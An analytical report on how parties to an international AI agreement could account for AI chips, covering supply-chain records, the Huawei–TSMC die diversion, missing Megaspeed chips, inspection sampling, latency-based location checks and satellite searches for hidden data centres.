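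American investigators evidently don't trust the paperwork alone, since they have put location trackers in some server shipments, as Nusca reported in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in China* (2025). According to OODA Loop, people in the industry knew of trackers in machines from Dell and Supermicro. A tracker can show a shipment's real destination, but only if somebody already suspected that shipment.

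Older chips cause a different problem because owners sell them second-hand, strip them for parts or forget about them, and nobody has had to report a burned-out chip. An accountant may also write a chip off years before it stops working. Sales records from 2020 may be incomplete too, but an A100 from that year has only about a third of an H100's processing performance, so a few thousand missing ones matter less. The error in R is harder to reduce, because a broken chip scrapped in 2023 can't be inspected, even if the owner is telling the truth.

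For Washington, the biggest gap in tracing is chips made in Chinese fabs. Companies that answer to the Chinese state hold SMIC's wafer counts, test results and customer lists, and the state could have all of these records rewritten before an auditor saw them. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese-made compute runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, which indicates how uncertain the total is. Foreign records offer some check. According to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay over $252 million for 56 illegal re-exports of chipmaking equipment to SMIC, worth about $126 million. Toolmakers' sales records could help analysts put a ceiling on the number of wafers a Chinese fab can process, though a loose one, because the same machines also make phone processors.

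Memory is a tighter check for now. Chinese companies could not yet make advanced high-bandwidth memory at scale in 2025, IFP wrote, and Huawei had stockpiled about a year's supply after news of American controls leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024. Once Chinese factories can make enough, the evidence from foreign suppliers will disappear. Beijing would have a similar worry about fabs in the United States, which could in principle fill a secret government order.

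### A test: Huawei's dies from TSMC

The largest known failure of chip records began at TSMC, whose books auditors would probably trust most. American rules, which Taiwan supports, have barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. According to TechSpot's account of Reuters reporting, Huawei got around the ban by giving its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC as its own. TSMC's records therefore listed a customer, a design and a wafer count, but not the company the dies were for.

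The scheme came to light in autumn 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei product. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* identifies it as the Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card. The card contained an Ascend 910B processor with a die from TSMC. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions* reports that the die matched one Sophgo had ordered, and that TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market, and TSMC denied delivering anything to Huawei after September 2020. Washington put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025, Verdict reports.

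In early 2025, within months of the discovery, government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TSMC's records of Sophgo's orders would be the natural source for that figure. In April 2025 Reuters reported, in a story carried by the South China Morning Post, that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) added that it was unclear how and when the case would end.

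The number of dies is still uncertain. IFP also gives more than two million for Huawei's purchases through shell companies, and separately counts over three million that TSMC made for all Chinese AI efforts, some of them legally. A figure of 2.9 million through Sophgo alone also circulates, but it deserves less weight because it comes from a repost on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Huawei's later 910C chip combines two dies, so two million dies could make at most about one million 910Cs, or roughly 770,000 H100e, before any losses in packaging. With 2.9 million dies, the maximum would be about 1.1 million H100e. The difference, some 350,000 H100e, is over half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China.

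Auditors under a deal would have counted the AI dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, provided they checked what each design was for. They would be totaling chips for all of China, and Sophgo is a Chinese company. The front company in the Supermicro case would have caused a larger error in a national count, because the invoices listed those servers as being in another country.

However, nobody discovered the scheme by reading records. A firm found the mismatch by examining a Huawei card under a microscope, after TSMC had already made the dies. Auditors should therefore take apart a random sample of each country's chips and compare the dies with the factories' lists. They should also count dies and memory in storage. TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies, along with older memory, in several samples of the 910C a year later, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components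 in Top AI Chips* (2025). A balance that included only finished chips would leave out parts that a packaging plant could turn into a covert stock after the deal began.

### Locating the chips that already exist

Auditors could look for hidden data centres instead of tracing chips through production and sales records. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracing chips is more reliable.

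Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can reliably detect the data centres that matter. A cheating government could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 and link them over a network. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 existing data centres already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Even if the split made a training run 30% more expensive, the government could afford it. More efficient chips also make a given amount of compute easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in processing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the same compute would need about a tenth of the power after five years.

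They also point out that an agreement is mainly about the chips. Most data centres do other work (over 80% of the industry's power went to uses other than AI when they wrote), and some run classified government networks at sites that no state would want foreigners to visit. Fewer than 20 fabs are needed to produce the world's AI chips, and monitoring them is easier than monitoring thousands of buildings. The proposal is to first locate the chips through declarations, inspections or fab records, and then keep watch so that none leave unnoticed.

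This argument is strong for chips made after monitoring begins. It is weaker for chips already sold, because the only starting point for tracing them is the patchy records described above, and Scher and Thiergart themselves recommend watching data-centre construction as well. Tracking also needs to come before checks on what chips compute. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft about such checks on known chips, said its scheme still needs chip tracking that both sides trust, since a government could build data centres the other side doesn't know about. The draft's author agreed and called the problem very important, but left it out of scope.

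The technical appendix to MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.) has the most detailed plan for chips already sold. It sets deadlines by cluster size, starting with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to complete a 10^24 FLOP run | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
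| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

These times assume that each H100 sustains about 10^15 operations a second, twice the rate used for the table of hidden stocks in the opening section. For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the deadline falls at about the time a training run started on the first day would reach the forbidden size. Because most AI chips are in relatively few big facilities, the plan would register most of the compute within days, but most of the clusters much later.

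To improve the estimate of acquisitions in the chip balance, the draft relies on supply-chain tracking. Auditors would collect the last few years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, and compare them with what owners have declared. Scher and colleagues rate this very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of every size down to 16 H100e. They rate it only somewhat useful to a government rounding up its own clusters of 100 or fewer, presumably because sales records are better for checking a total than for locating particular chips. They argue that even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through some traceable channel. Huawei did buy through such a channel, but for years its purchases could be traced only as far as Sophgo.

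The draft also suggests that foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales data instead of the complete records. Sampling can detect widespread falsification. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the chance is only about 3% if one order in 10,000 is false, and a single order can contain thousands of chips. Inspectors should therefore make the chance of selecting a record proportional to the number of chips it covers, and check every large order.

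Monitoring the black market can help find chips that sales records miss. Scher and colleagues propose watching smuggling networks, informal resellers and repair shops. They estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China, a range close to Epoch AI's. Police could also pose as buyers or sellers in sting operations in their own countries, but Scher and colleagues do not expect any country to let foreign police do this on its territory.

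The draft's best idea for scrapped chips is for governments to buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. Owners would then have a reason to hand over dead chips, and nobody could secretly repair one or claim to have lost a chip that still works. This would reduce the error in R from then on but do little about chips already thrown away.

For located chips, the draft relies first on its compulsory register of clusters and then on inspections. Software updates could also add location checks to some chips, but owners could decline the updates, and Scher and colleagues do not expect the security of current chips to withstand a determined government. The draft's other methods, including satellite images, power data, interviews and whistleblowers, mainly help find places and people that do not appear in any record.

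### Deciding what an imbalance means

A gap of 200,000 H100e in a chip balance may come from recordkeeping errors rather than hidden chips. Someone may have counted chips twice when Nvidia replaced them under warranty, entered eight-chip servers as single chips, or missed a shipment in transit at the end of the year. Epoch AI counted some of Oracle's chips twice, though Oracle was not hiding anything. A fair objection to relying on records is that an official must still decide whether a gap is a clerical error or a sign of a covert project. That decision may be biased, since a government may accept a weak explanation to preserve the deal or treat a typing mistake as a violation to justify leaving it.

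Better records make this decision easier but do not remove it. With the large errors in the first row of the example, an honest party's books would show a gap of 200,000 H100e or more about 37% of the time, so a gap that size would hardly justify a diplomatic note. With the small errors in the last row, an honest party would show such a gap only about 8% of the time, and the other side should want an explanation. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If the two sides agreed to investigate any gap that honest errors would produce less than 5% of the time, and drew up a new balance each year for ten years, an honest party would still have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The sides would therefore have to treat such a gap as a reason to investigate, not as a finding of guilt.

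A second reply is that chips have serial numbers, so auditors can compare the factory's list with the inspectors' list and identify which chips are missing, when they were shipped and who bought them. These details are easier to argue about than a gap between two totals. An honest government can respond with the chips, a warranty claim or a customs form, while a cheating government can produce the chips only by giving them up. This seems the strongest reply to the objection, because it replaces much of the judgement with a task that the government either completes or doesn't. It fails for chips that a smuggler sold without the government's knowledge, because even an honest government may have no evidence of what happened to them.

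Comparing the balance across years also helps distinguish honest mistakes from repeated diversion. Mistakes should push the balance up in some years and down in others, whereas a party that keeps diverting chips will push it the same way every year. Neither a single theft at the start of the deal nor a bias in the method, such as a wrong conversion from Huawei chips to H100e, would leave this pattern.

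MIRI's draft adds a procedure in which a party with a concern notifies the other, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, allows 10 days for an explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining party can take the matter to an executive council, which can compile evidence, demand additional monitoring, make a violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. The council can also order an inspection of a suspected site, and the country must grant access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

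The council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its founding members are the United States and China, so the government under suspicion could block an inspection. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this weakness by giving both countries all the data the agreement produces and letting each run its own verification. The United States could then conclude without China's consent that China was cheating, but it would again be weighing the evidence alone, with its own biases, and would have to choose between accepting the doubt and threatening the deal.

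### How long the tracing would take

MIRI's deadlines assume that governments have prepared, for example by tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement begins. The table compares the sourced times with rough inferences about how long each step would take with little preparation. Nobody has done this kind of tracing across two rival countries, so the inferred times could easily be off by a factor of two.

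| Step | Sourced time | Inferred time |
|---|---|---|
| Collect records from chip designers, TSMC and memory makers | – | 1 to 3 months |
| Match them to clusters above 10,000 H100e | Day 1 (MIRI target for registration) | 3 to 6 months |
| Register clusters above 100 H100e | Day 100 (MIRI target) | 6 to 12 months |
| Register clusters of 16 to 100 H100e | Year 2 (MIRI target) | 2 to 4 years |
| Follow chips through resellers abroad | TSMC case unresolved about six months after discovery | 1 to 3 years |
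| Reconstruct past output of Chinese fabs | – | 1 to 2 years, with continuing doubt |
| Get an explanation for one discrepancy | 5 days (MIRI's draft) | Weeks, or months if resellers are involved |

The first steps should go fairly quickly because few companies are involved and they already keep electronic records for billing. Matching the records to owners takes longer, since auditors have to reconcile different product names, dates and company structures. Tracing chips sold through resellers takes longer still. An auditor who finds a false address has to start again with the next company in the chain, possibly in a country that has not signed the deal and does not have to answer the auditor's requests.

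For the Chinese fabs, auditors would need to compare years of wafer logs with tool sales, memory imports and the serial numbers of chips found in data centres. They could probably narrow the range within two years. Washington's trust in the result would depend on how many of those comparisons use records that Beijing does not control. Chips scrapped before the deal may have left no records, and if so, more auditing would not reduce that part of the error in R.

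## Inspecting declared sites and checking where chips are

Factory and sales records show who acquired a chip, but the owner may no longer have it a day later. The other side can send inspectors or use location checks to find out whether the chip is still where its owner says. Inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and placed physical inspection in the first category.

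### What inspectors do at a declared site

An audit starts with the declaration, a list that gives each chip's serial number, model, building, rack and server. Inspectors count the chips in a hall, match their serial numbers to the list, and then compare the list with factory and sales records.

A cheating party has a reason to list chips that are not there. If records show that it bought 30,000 chips and it has moved them to a hidden site, omitting them from the list would leave them unaccounted for in the chip balance. Listing them makes the balance look right until someone checks the rack and finds nothing, or finds weaker chips with the wrong labels.

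Labels are easy to copy, so inspectors need better proof of a chip's identity. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture, and software can use them to produce a signed report. An inspector could send the chip a fresh random number and check the signature on the reply. China might reasonably doubt a test that relies on an American company's keys, as the United States would with Huawei's, so each side would probably also want to take away a few chips to examine.

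Inspectors should also pick chips in the hall and look for them on the list. This turns up chips that are undeclared or that the party has also listed at another site.

After the count, inspectors can put seals on cabinets and doors that show whether anyone has opened them. Data centres routinely replace failed hardware, so staff would have to break some seals and record why. Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard for this equipment, since inspectors can act once they know someone has interfered. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who count chips should also install cameras, which they could start doing immediately.

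Inspectors also have to come back, at times the operator cannot predict. If they visit a site at random, *v* times a year on average, the chance that they come at least once while the chips are gone for *t* years is 1 − e^(−*vt*). Suppose an operator empties a hall of 25,000 H100e for three months, long enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run elsewhere. The inspectors have a 39% chance of arriving while the hall is empty if they average two visits a year, and a 95% chance if they average twelve. Fixed dates would be nearly useless because the operator could put the chips back in time. Seals and cameras cover the gaps between visits at much lower cost than monthly trips.

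### How many chips they need to check

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. Let *d* be the share of declared chips that are missing and *n* the number that inspectors draw at random from the whole list. Each draw has a chance of 1 − *d* of picking a chip that is really there. The chance that every draw does so is (1 − *d*)^*n*, and therefore

*chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − d)^n*

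If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 checks have a 1 − 0.99^299 chance, or just over 95%, of finding at least one missing chip. The table gives the number of checks needed for other shortfalls, using the example of a party that has declared 3 million H100 chips.

| Share of declared chips missing | Chips missing out of 3 million | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
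| 10% | 300,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 300 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the missing share. This hardly depends on how many chips are declared, so 299 checks work about as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000. Conversely, if inspectors check 299 chips and find them all, the upper limit on the missing share is 1% at 95% confidence. If one of the 299 is missing, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

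If each check takes ten minutes, which is a guess, 2,995 checks would take about 500 hours, or two working weeks for a team of six, plus travel. A few months should therefore be enough to rule out a false declaration of more than 3,000 chips out of 3 million. A party that had diverted 3,000 H100s would need about two years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run with them.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose the chips themselves and can reach any of them. If the operator chooses which halls they see, the inspectors learn nothing about the other halls. Chips that disappear together also count as roughly one check, so if whole servers go missing, checking all eight chips in a server is little better than checking one. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a missing chip. If a trick fools them half the time, they need 598 checks to catch a 1% shortfall.

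Inspectors choose which chips to check from the owner's declared list, so no number of checks will find a chip that was never declared. A party with 3 million genuine chips on its list and 300,000 in an undeclared building would pass every audit. Finding that building requires a search for undeclared sites.

Audits indirectly help analysts estimate the covert stock. Once inspectors have confirmed and sealed the declared chips, a party can hardly move them into its covert stock, so later growth would have to come from new production or smuggling. Audits also test the sales records. If 4% of the chips that inspectors sample in the data halls appear in no seller's records, analysts should widen their estimate of how many chips the party acquired. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the records are complete, since a cheating party would prefer to hide the chips that no record mentions.

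### Visits to Megaspeed

No state has inspected another's AI chips in this way. The nearest examples are visits by Nvidia and American officials to companies that bought chips. The best known of these companies is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that is apparently missing about 50,000 chips.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's facilities repeatedly and seen "no evidence of diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). It added that the visits "confirmed the GPUs are where they are supposed to be". The American government was already investigating Megaspeed by then. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. Also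 in June, Commerce officials and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that a buyer still has controlled goods and is using them as it said it would.

Nvidia's statement and the apparent gap could both be accurate. Visitors may have found every chip that was supposed to be in the buildings they entered, while other chips Megaspeed had imported were elsewhere. Nvidia has not said how many chips it counted or which list it used, and the choice of list can matter more than the number of visits. At the Supermicro case's average of $31,000 a chip, Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports come to roughly 150,000 chips, so the missing 50,000 would be about a third. If inspectors picked eight chips at random from Nvidia's sales records and asked Megaspeed to produce them, there would be a 96% chance that it could not produce at least one. The total number of chips is a rough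 inference, but the shortfall is so large that this chance would not change much if the total were wrong by half.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and by late November 2026, 17 months after the end-use check, the authorities had not disclosed any charges against it. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The department cited the risk that listed companies might divert computing technology, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The listing is a judgement about future sales and does not establish where the existing chips are.

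Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry had tried for months, without success, to establish whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported its imports. The Malaysian prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. Megaspeed announced on 12 November that it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips, but did not say how many it owned. The inventory would be useful if the firm compares it with Nvidia's sales records, but if the firm counts only the chips Megaspeed shows it, the inventory will have the same weakness as the earlier visits.

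### The reach of end-use checks

The Commerce Department can make only a limited number of these visits. Its six officers for East, South and Southeast Asia would together have about 1,300 working days a year to cover every kind of controlled product. The officers also need the host country's help, which Singapore gave in the Megaspeed case but China restricts. The United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers, but the licence conditions are hard to audit and enforce after export, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

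Under new rules, more sales need monitoring. Guidance issued on 31 May 2026 made clear that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad require a licence. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that favours stronger controls, criticises the guidance for containing no new means of enforcement. Since 19 November, shipments of the most powerful AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have also needed a licence, with exemptions for American companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

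Chip sellers do some of the checking themselves. Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that they still had their servers, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Sellers know their customers but also want to keep their business. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that the alleged scheme in the case against Supermicro's cofounder relied on a "rotating cast" of brokers. American authorities have also uncovered schemes in which companies removed chips from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's 2025 article on Megaspeed.

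Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest a broader model, the State Department's Blue Lantern programme for arms exports. Its officials check a sale before granting the licence, before shipment and after delivery. Blue Lantern follows individual sales, but a deal's inspectors would need to check an owner's whole stock. They would have some advantages over today's officials, including a right of entry and a complete list to draw from. But they would face a harder opponent, because a cheating government could control the site, its staff and the police outside.

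### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a random number to a chip and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than

*maximum distance = speed of light × t ÷ 2*

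Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away, allowing for the round trip. The nearest large Chinese territory, the southern tip of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably less than 1,000 km away, but a careful verifier would not rely on that.

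The check can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away, since a slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a congested network. If servers in different places run the check, each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

These checks work better for export controls than for an AI deal. Export officials mostly want to know whether a chip is in China, and a bound of 1,000 km is often good enough. Under a deal, hidden chips would probably be in the same country as the declared ones, perhaps an hour's drive away. To tell the two sites apart, verifiers would need a landmark server in or near the declared building and very steady reply times, because every tenth of a millisecond of unexplained delay can widen the circle's radius by as much as 15 km. A deal would therefore still need cameras, seals or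 visits to show that a chip had stayed in its hall.

Even coarse location checks could save inspectors a lot of work. Suppose 1% of a party's 3 million chips are offline for repairs at any moment and so can't respond to the checks. Those 30,000 chips are about as many as a 10^26 FLOP run needs for three months, so the other side could not ignore them. But if inspectors picked 299 of them at random and found every one in its rack or the repair room, the upper limit on missing chips among the 30,000 would be 1%, or 300. Inspectors would have to pick almost 30,000 chips from the full list to get the same assurance without location checks.

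### What a retrofit needs and what exists so far

For recent Nvidia chips, the retrofit may need only software. The H100 has a protected area that isolates code and data even from the chip's owner, and Ansari reports that the researchers Brass and Aarne estimated a location check could run there. They thought several dozen landmark servers would be enough, at a total cost below $1 million over several years, which covers only the servers and their upkeep. Owners would also have to install the software and keep a network connection to the landmarks. A classified site with no outside connection would need a landmark inside the building, and chips without a suitable protected area would need another method.

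Most published assessments of location verification are optimistic. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal informed by interviews with seven professors, calls it practical and implementable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists compute location among the things that can be verified now or soon. Ansari is a little more cautious. In April 2026 he rated location checks "near-term", meaning that they need more engineering but no scientific breakthrough, and he says that checks able to resist physical tampering require further research.

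By late 2026, public work on verification was still mostly proposals and pilots. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, proposes an architecture for discussion and was written for a June meeting of policy and technology specialists on verifying exported AI systems. In August, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, described a pilot on a single rack of H200s that concerned what chips compute, not where they are. The export rules of 19 November rely on licences, which control where a seller may send a chip but cannot show where it is a year later. A bill before Congress in February addressed a different gap, the use of American chips by foreign customers over the internet.

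### How long the equipment would take

Published estimates of the lead time for verification technology seem to differ by a factor of four or more. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for Plan A's monitoring equipment. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of research and development, followed by about 4 years before enough chips have the new features, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

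The shorter estimate is for Plan A's equipment, which would monitor licensed data centres and which auditors could install around existing chips. The longer estimate is for new functions inside the chips, such as a meter that counts their operations. For these, designers have to change the chip, factories have to make it, and owners have to replace most of their old chips. Neither estimate applies to the software location checks described above, for which Ansari gives no number of years.

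| Technology | Lead time | Ready if work starts in January 2027 | Ready if work starts in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, seals and cameras | None | At once | At once |
| Plan A's monitoring equipment | 1 to 2 years | 2028 to 2029 | 2030 to 2031 |
| New functions inside chips | 5.5 to 8 years | mid-2032 to 2035 | mid-2034 to 2037 |

In Plan A's scenario, the deal begins in 2029, so its equipment could be ready on time if governments or donors paid for the work beforehand. The blog's author says he recently recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he probably knows the projects well but also has some reason to hope they finish quickly. His estimate covers only getting the technology ready, and installing it in every licensed data centre would take longer.

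The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is somewhat less precise, concluding that verifying rules on AI development in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One way to do this would involve building and installing special-purpose hardware. The report deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions, so its agreement with Plan A's rough timing is more reassuring. In either case, new on-chip functions would arrive too late to help in the first years of a deal signed before 2030, when the upper limit on the covert stock would be highest.

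### What inspections give away

Better inspections could make a deal harder to reach. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that each gain in assurance tends to expose something valuable, and that trying to protect it creates new doubts.

His example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not scientific results. Inspections also gave both sides a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

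Daley sees the same problem in a deal that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs. An inspector who checks a run may learn how fast a country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Data that seems harmless today may also reveal much more when future AI systems analyse it. The inspected government then restricts access, which leaves more uncertainty. Opponents of the deal at home point to that uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which revives the fear of spying.

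The argument is strongest for checks on what chips compute. Counting chips reveals less, though it still discloses the size and address of every declared site, which a military planner would find useful. Random sampling reduces the exposure further. The party could add a random number to each line of its chip list, so that nobody could guess the contents, and then turn the line into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the line and that nobody can turn back into the original. It would hand over all 3 million hashes on the first day. Inspectors would pick 2,995 of them at random, and the party would reveal only those lines. The inspectors would have the same 95% chance of catching a 0.1% shortfall, while 99.9% of the list would stay secret. Daley's trade-off still exists, but some designs give the same assurance with less disclosure.

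Researchers have proposed similar checks on what chips compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world to record hashes of all the data that passes. An auditor could later pick any stretch of traffic, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a privacy-preserving facility for checking. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which isolated machines of several different kinds repeat a sample of the work, so that no single machine has to be trusted. The system also wipes chips' memory to help prevent evasion and leaks.

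Network taps might be affordable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the much faster links between chips would cost 0.2% to 1.5%, or $20 million to $150 million, and would probably have to record random samples because the traffic is too heavy to capture in full.

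These proposals answer part of Daley's argument. He calls for "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it and let the inspected party check what the other side collected. Hashes and sealed facilities are attempts to do this. Daley accepts that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but he points out that nobody has shown that this works across a whole regime against a hostile state. A pilot on one rack does not show it either. Sealed facilities also cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with satellite images, power data and job adverts.

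The proposals do even less about the last step in Daley's loop, the dispute over how much doubt is acceptable. The sampling formula shows why engineers cannot settle it. Suppose an honest party's list gives the wrong location for 0.05% of its chips because of clerical errors and recent repairs. Inspectors would have a 14% chance of finding at least one mismatch with 299 checks and a 78% chance with 2,995, so a more thorough audit would usually find an error that the deal's opponents could complain about.

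The parties could agree in advance that up to five mismatches in 2,995 checks require only an explanation. An honest party would exceed that number less than once in 200 audits. But an audit that stayed within the allowance would rule out only shortfalls of about 0.35% or more, instead of 0.1%, which raises the upper limit on missing chips from 3,000 to 10,500 out of 3 million. To distinguish a mismatch rate of 0.1% from the 0.05% expected of an honest party as reliably, inspectors would need about 50,000 checks, and the inspected party would have to reveal about seventeen times as much of its list.

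## Searching for undeclared data centres

Audits check the buildings a party has declared, so finding undeclared ones takes a separate search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts this search as one of four tasks in checking a deal on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. The other three tasks are to check whether the owner of declared chips used them as it said, whether that use obeyed the rules, and whether the owner also used them for something else. A cheating party will exploit the weakest of these checks, so a deal is only about as strong as that check. Once inspectors can count declared chips well, the weakest check is probably the search for undeclared ones.

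### The signs a site leaves

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can see when the owner isn't hiding a data centre. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* starts in October 2023, when builders began clearing the land after an official ceremony. In June 2025, analysts judged that the first building was running, because it was structurally complete and its cooling fans had left the coloured smears that moving parts leave in satellite images. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above some of its cooling towers. In May, cars parked in front of a second building helped convince them that it was open too. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, and a local government notice later helped the analysts predict when a fourth would open.

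A covert data centre would not be publicly announced, but it would still need electricity, and its chips would turn almost all of that electricity into heat that has to leave the building. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a factory or warehouse. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts can identify most of these features in satellite images if each pixel covers no more than 50 centimetres of ground.

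The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of how much power a site's computers use. Epoch AI multiplies the number of cooling units by their estimated capacity and adjusts for overheads. Where it could compare the results with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, they fell between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Epoch tuned its model on the same comparisons, so the errors at a new site may be larger. When its analysts mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

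Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in late 2024 that satellites could do much to track compute, arguing that images reveal little about how many chips a building holds, which type they are, or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists report accepts that no satellite can see indoor hardware, but argues that images can confirm construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch's project, so the report and the project are not independent sources. Heim and Pilz's objection matters less in a search for hidden sites than in an estimate of a country's total compute, because the search only has to locate the sites, and inspectors can then count the chips.

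Cooling equipment, transformers and generators also come from suppliers who keep records, and somebody has to build and staff the site. An intelligence service or an inspector might find evidence that satellite images cannot show, such as invoices or a disgruntled worker's account.

The physical signs of a covert stock are easier to see when the stock is larger or its chips are less efficient. Horinger, which probably uses Huawei's Ascend chips, draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, draws 946 MW for about 1.1 million H100e, or 0.85 kilowatts each. The table applies these two rates to the hidden stocks needed to complete a training run in three months.

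| Hidden stock (H100e) | Run completed in three months | Power at Horinger's rate | Power at Colossus 2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10^24 FLOP | 0.5 MW | 0.2 MW |
| 25,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 52 MW | 21 MW |
| 250,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 525 MW | 213 MW |

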